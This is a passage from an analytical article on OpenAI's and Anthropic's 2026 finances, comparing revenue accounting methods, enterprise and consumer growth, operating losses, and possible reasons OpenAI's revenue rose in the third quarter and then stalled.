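The implied total matches OpenAI's reported second-quarter revenue, so Friar's figures are consistent with each other. But by those figures, enterprise made up only 37.5% of that revenue, and on 31 March OpenAI had claimed more than 40%. Taken literally, these percentages mean that the enterprise share fell just after OpenAI turned toward business customers.

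Rounding could explain this. If enterprise supplied 52% of third-quarter revenue and had grown 95%, its share in the second quarter would have been 40%. The 52% figure would fit Brockman's statement that businesses supplied more than half.

The definitions may also differ. OpenAI said that enterprise's annualized revenue doubled in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That would compare the end of September with the end of June, whereas Friar seems to have compared one whole quarter with another. OpenAI could also have changed which customers it counts as enterprise. Even on the most favorable reading, the enterprise share didn't rise between March and June. All of the progress came after June, though it was quick. OpenAI had expected enterprise to reach half of revenue only by the end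 of the year, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026).

### Why $70 billion became $50 billion

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion. The higher figure counted sales by OpenAI's partners the way Anthropic does, and OpenAI had given it to investors who wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI hadn't lost any business between the two reports.

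When a cloud company sells Claude, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Accounting rules allow both methods, because the right one depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product.

Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and those sales made up half of its revenue last year, according to Reuters' analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*. These figures make it possible to estimate third-quarter revenue on a common basis.

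| Method | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| As each company reports it | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Partners' cut taken out of Anthropic's revenue | $10.0 billion | About $15.6 billion |
| Partner sales added in full to OpenAI's revenue | About $14 billion | $17.0 billion |

The second row assumes that partners still supplied half of Anthropic's revenue. The third assumes that OpenAI's total would have been 40% higher all quarter, as in September. Anthropic leads in every row, but its lead shrinks from 70% to about 20% if OpenAI uses Anthropic's method.

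In an April memo, Dresser told OpenAI's staff that Anthropic's reported annualized revenue of about $30 billion was about $8 billion too high. The 16% figure also casts doubt on that claim. Even if Anthropic had made every sale through a partner, a 16% cut would have come to only $4.8 billion.

The size of the correction to OpenAI's own figure is harder to explain. If OpenAI's partners also kept 16%, they would have to sell $125 billion of its products a year for their cut to reach $20 billion. OpenAI must therefore be recording a much smaller share of some partner sales, or none of them. Reuters wrote that OpenAI leaves out sales through Amazon and Google. But those companies only began selling its products in 2026, while Microsoft has sold OpenAI's models for years, so Microsoft probably accounts for most of the $20 billion.

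How OpenAI annualizes its revenue is also uncertain. In February it reportedly multiplied revenue from the last four weeks by 12. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, described a method that combines revenue from active subscriptions with projected customer usage over a year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

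### The losses

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to documents that the Wall Street Journal saw. An operating loss is the amount by which a business's operating costs exceed its revenue, and an adjusted loss leaves out some of those costs, often including the shares the company gives employees. Landymore gave the loss as $13.5 billion, which may include the omitted costs, but neither Landymore nor the Journal explains the difference.

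Because revenue grew faster than the loss, the adjusted operating margin improved from -150% to -109%. OpenAI spent $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $2.51 in the second. PitchBook had put the figure at $2.22 for the first quarter, so most of the improvement reversed the second quarter's increase. OpenAI's costs also rose by about $4.1 billion between the second and third quarters, while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion. Part of the added spending will have gone to training future models, so the increase doesn't show that OpenAI loses money on each new customer.

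OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned, according to a report in The Information that Forlini cited. If its annualized revenue stays at $50 billion until the end of December, its revenue for the year will be about $35 billion. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If it can spend all of that, the money will last almost three more years at the current rate.

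### Anthropic's results

Anthropic was much closer to breaking even than OpenAI. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that it lost roughly $1.67 billion in the first quarter. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

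Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on computing power rented at short notice, which is much more expensive than capacity reserved for years at a time, and $2.0 billion in charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Excluding the donation charges and employees' pay in shares, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. OpenAI's adjusted margin of -109% may exclude different costs, but differences in definition are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

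Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Nolan noted that lower prices and contract discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. OpenAI's price cuts may have forced some of those reductions, but the reductions explain little of the slowdown. With the $600 million added back, Anthropic would still have grown by only 52%.

Most of Anthropic's growth came from customers it already had. It reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning a typical group of customers was spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. In the year to the end of September, more than 1,900 customers each paid it over $1 million, and about 250 paid over $10 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

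Ramp's index misses this kind of growth because it doesn't measure how much each business spends. Its June figures, which put Anthropic about three points ahead, also predate ChatGPT Work, so they can't show whether OpenAI's rebound came from new customers or larger bills.

OpenRouter's data is more recent but covers mainly developers, who can easily switch models. Anthropic had regained the lead there by mid-October, and in early December Forlini reported that Google's new Gemini 4 Neon model was taking a growing share.

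### The consumer business

OpenAI's consumer business grew even though the company was supposed to be turning away from it. Between March and November, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from more than 900 million to 1.2 billion, and its subscribers doubled to 100 million. The share of users who paid rose from about one in eighteen to one in twelve.

Revenue per subscriber probably fell a little. In March, OpenAI's consumer revenue, including ads, was at most $24 a month per subscriber. By the end of September, half of its $50 billion in annualized revenue came to about $21 a month for each of its 100 million subscribers. Many new subscribers may have chosen the $8 Go plan.

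Consumer revenue rose by about $830 million in the third quarter, and subscriptions must have supplied most of the increase. Ads contributed, but at the $1 billion annualized rate that OpenAI announced in August, they would account for at most $250 million of it.

Mills' sources said in September that OpenAI had added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025, which is hard to believe. By Friar's figures, consumer revenue grew 20% to an annualized $25 billion, an increase of about $4 billion. OpenAI's total revenue rose by about $14 billion in 2025. For the claim to be true, consumers would have to have supplied less than a third of that rise, even though they were OpenAI's main source of income that year.

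### What caused the rebound?

Judging the March decision requires knowing what caused any growth at OpenAI. The company moved chips and people from Sora to its main models and agents, so it can credit the decision with any growth from those products. Growth from price cuts or a renegotiated Microsoft contract would not be evidence that the decision worked, because OpenAI could have made those changes without closing anything.

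OpenAI's executives and the press have given four main explanations. Each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Better models | Fast growth after each strong release | 18% growth in the quarter of GPT-5.5, almost 50% in the quarter after GPT-5.6 arrived in ChatGPT Work |
| Lower prices | Usage rises faster than revenue, mainly among customers who can switch | Replit and Rippling moved work to OpenAI, which hasn't published its total usage |
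| Sales through more cloud companies | Growth through Amazon and Google | Friar expects most of the benefit in 2027 |
| The new app | Growth from July, among office workers as well as programmers | Enterprise revenue doubled, but OpenAI hasn't said how much came from Work |

**Better models.** The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the jump to demand for OpenAI's newer models and enterprise products. The dates only partly support this. OpenAI had needed Sora's chips for GPT-5.5, which was on sale for most of the second quarter, when growth was slow. GPT-5.5 was expensive and trailed Claude on a leading coding test, while GPT-5.6 Sol was newer and cheaper. If models drove the growth, customers seem to have cared about how a model's quality and price compared with Anthropic's rather than how much OpenAI had improved.

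Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times listed aggressive price cuts alongside new models and agents. Price cuts reduce revenue unless customers buy much more. If OpenAI's average price to businesses had fallen by 30%, they would have had to use almost three times as many tokens for revenue to double. The known deals are also small compared with the $2.5 billion rise in enterprise revenue. Replit's contract is worth more than $100 million a year, or about $25 million a quarter, so OpenAI would have needed about a hundred customers of that size to account for the rise.

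Discounts could still have led to more business use, since a company that tries OpenAI because of a low price may then give OpenAI's agents more work. But lower prices can't explain the consumer growth, because OpenAI didn't cut the price of Plus.

Selling through more cloud companies is the weakest explanation for OpenAI's third-quarter results. Reuters reported that OpenAI leaves sales through Amazon and Google out of its revenue. If so, those sales would hardly affect the figure.

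**The new app.** When Brockman made his remarks in November, 新浪网 gave a similar account, naming both GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work as reasons for the change. OpenAI launched Work with GPT-5.6 models, so the release dates can't be used to separate the app's effect from the model's. Revenue from office workers who don't program could be used for that, but OpenAI has published only user numbers. In July about a million people used Codex for work outside software. If each had paid $20 a month, OpenAI would have received $60 million a quarter from them, so individual subscriptions alone can't have doubled enterprise revenue. Businesses that pay by use could have contributed far more.

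Friar credited coding, cybersecurity products and dots, the agents that keep working between conversations. Dots can't have contributed to third-quarter revenue, because OpenAI announced them the day before the quarter ended and let customers use them free for the first month. Sales to small and medium-sized businesses also grew unusually fast, though accounts of her remarks differ. 杨 reported that these sales grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined, while 刘 (2026), in *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍*, reported only that they grew faster than in the past six quarters. The growth fits the idea that the new products reached beyond software companies and large contracts, although these sales would also include those to small software companies.

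Enterprise revenue grew five times as fast as consumer revenue, but that doesn't prove OpenAI's business products caused the faster growth. Many businesses pay by use and most consumers pay a flat fee, so the same improvement in a model would raise enterprise revenue much faster.

Anthropic's shortage of computing power may also have helped OpenAI. In the spring, some developers moved to OpenAI partly because Anthropic had tightened its usage limits. Anthropic was willing to spend $5.0 billion on expensive short-term capacity, which suggests that it still couldn't easily meet demand in the summer. The shortage would have sent some customers to OpenAI whatever OpenAI had decided in March.

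The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's models became good enough for long tasks while costing less than Anthropic's, and that Codex and Work gave businesses a way to use them. The March decision helped somewhat by giving more of the company's resources to those models and agents. But OpenAI was working on both before March, and nobody outside the company knows how many chips it freed by closing Sora.

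### Why did growth stop in the autumn?

At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion, roughly 20% below what the company had expected, which implies an internal target of a little over $60 billion. Consumer and business spending had both grown less since September than OpenAI expected, according to 东方财富网's *营收增长失速！OpenAI 11月年化收入500亿美元 比预期少20%* (2026), a summary of the Wall Street Journal's report.

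The poor reception of GPT-6.2 can't be the main reason revenue was flat, although the Journal put at least part of the blame on it. Revenue had been flat since the end of September, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November, so it was on sale for only the last two weeks of that period. One early tester said he "genuinely hated" parts of GPT-6.2 and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but he was very impressed by GPT-6.2's computer use.

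Anthropic's release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September fits the dates better. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its biggest advance of the year, less than three weeks earlier, but at more than twice the list price of Opus 5.5. If customers choose between the two companies on quality and price, Opus 5.5 could have ended OpenAI's run of growth even though OpenAI's models were still improving.

A general slowdown in AI spending is another possibility, and some large customers did resist bigger contracts that autumn. Anthropic's fourth-quarter results will help test this. In late November Parekh put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion, compared with an average of $68 billion in the third quarter. Such a clear rise would suggest that the problem was OpenAI's alone, but the figure needs confirming because Landymore gives $81 billion as the amount Anthropic raised in its IPO.

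OpenAI responded to the reports by calling itself "rapidly growing" and citing its third-quarter enterprise growth, which doesn't show how it did in October and November. It also cited its advertising and its cybersecurity program, Daybreak.

OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue may show growth even if sales have been flat since September. Sales rose throughout the third quarter and reached an annual rate of $50 billion by the end, but the quarter's total was $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year. If sales stay at the $50 billion rate through December, OpenAI will report about $12.5 billion for the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third.
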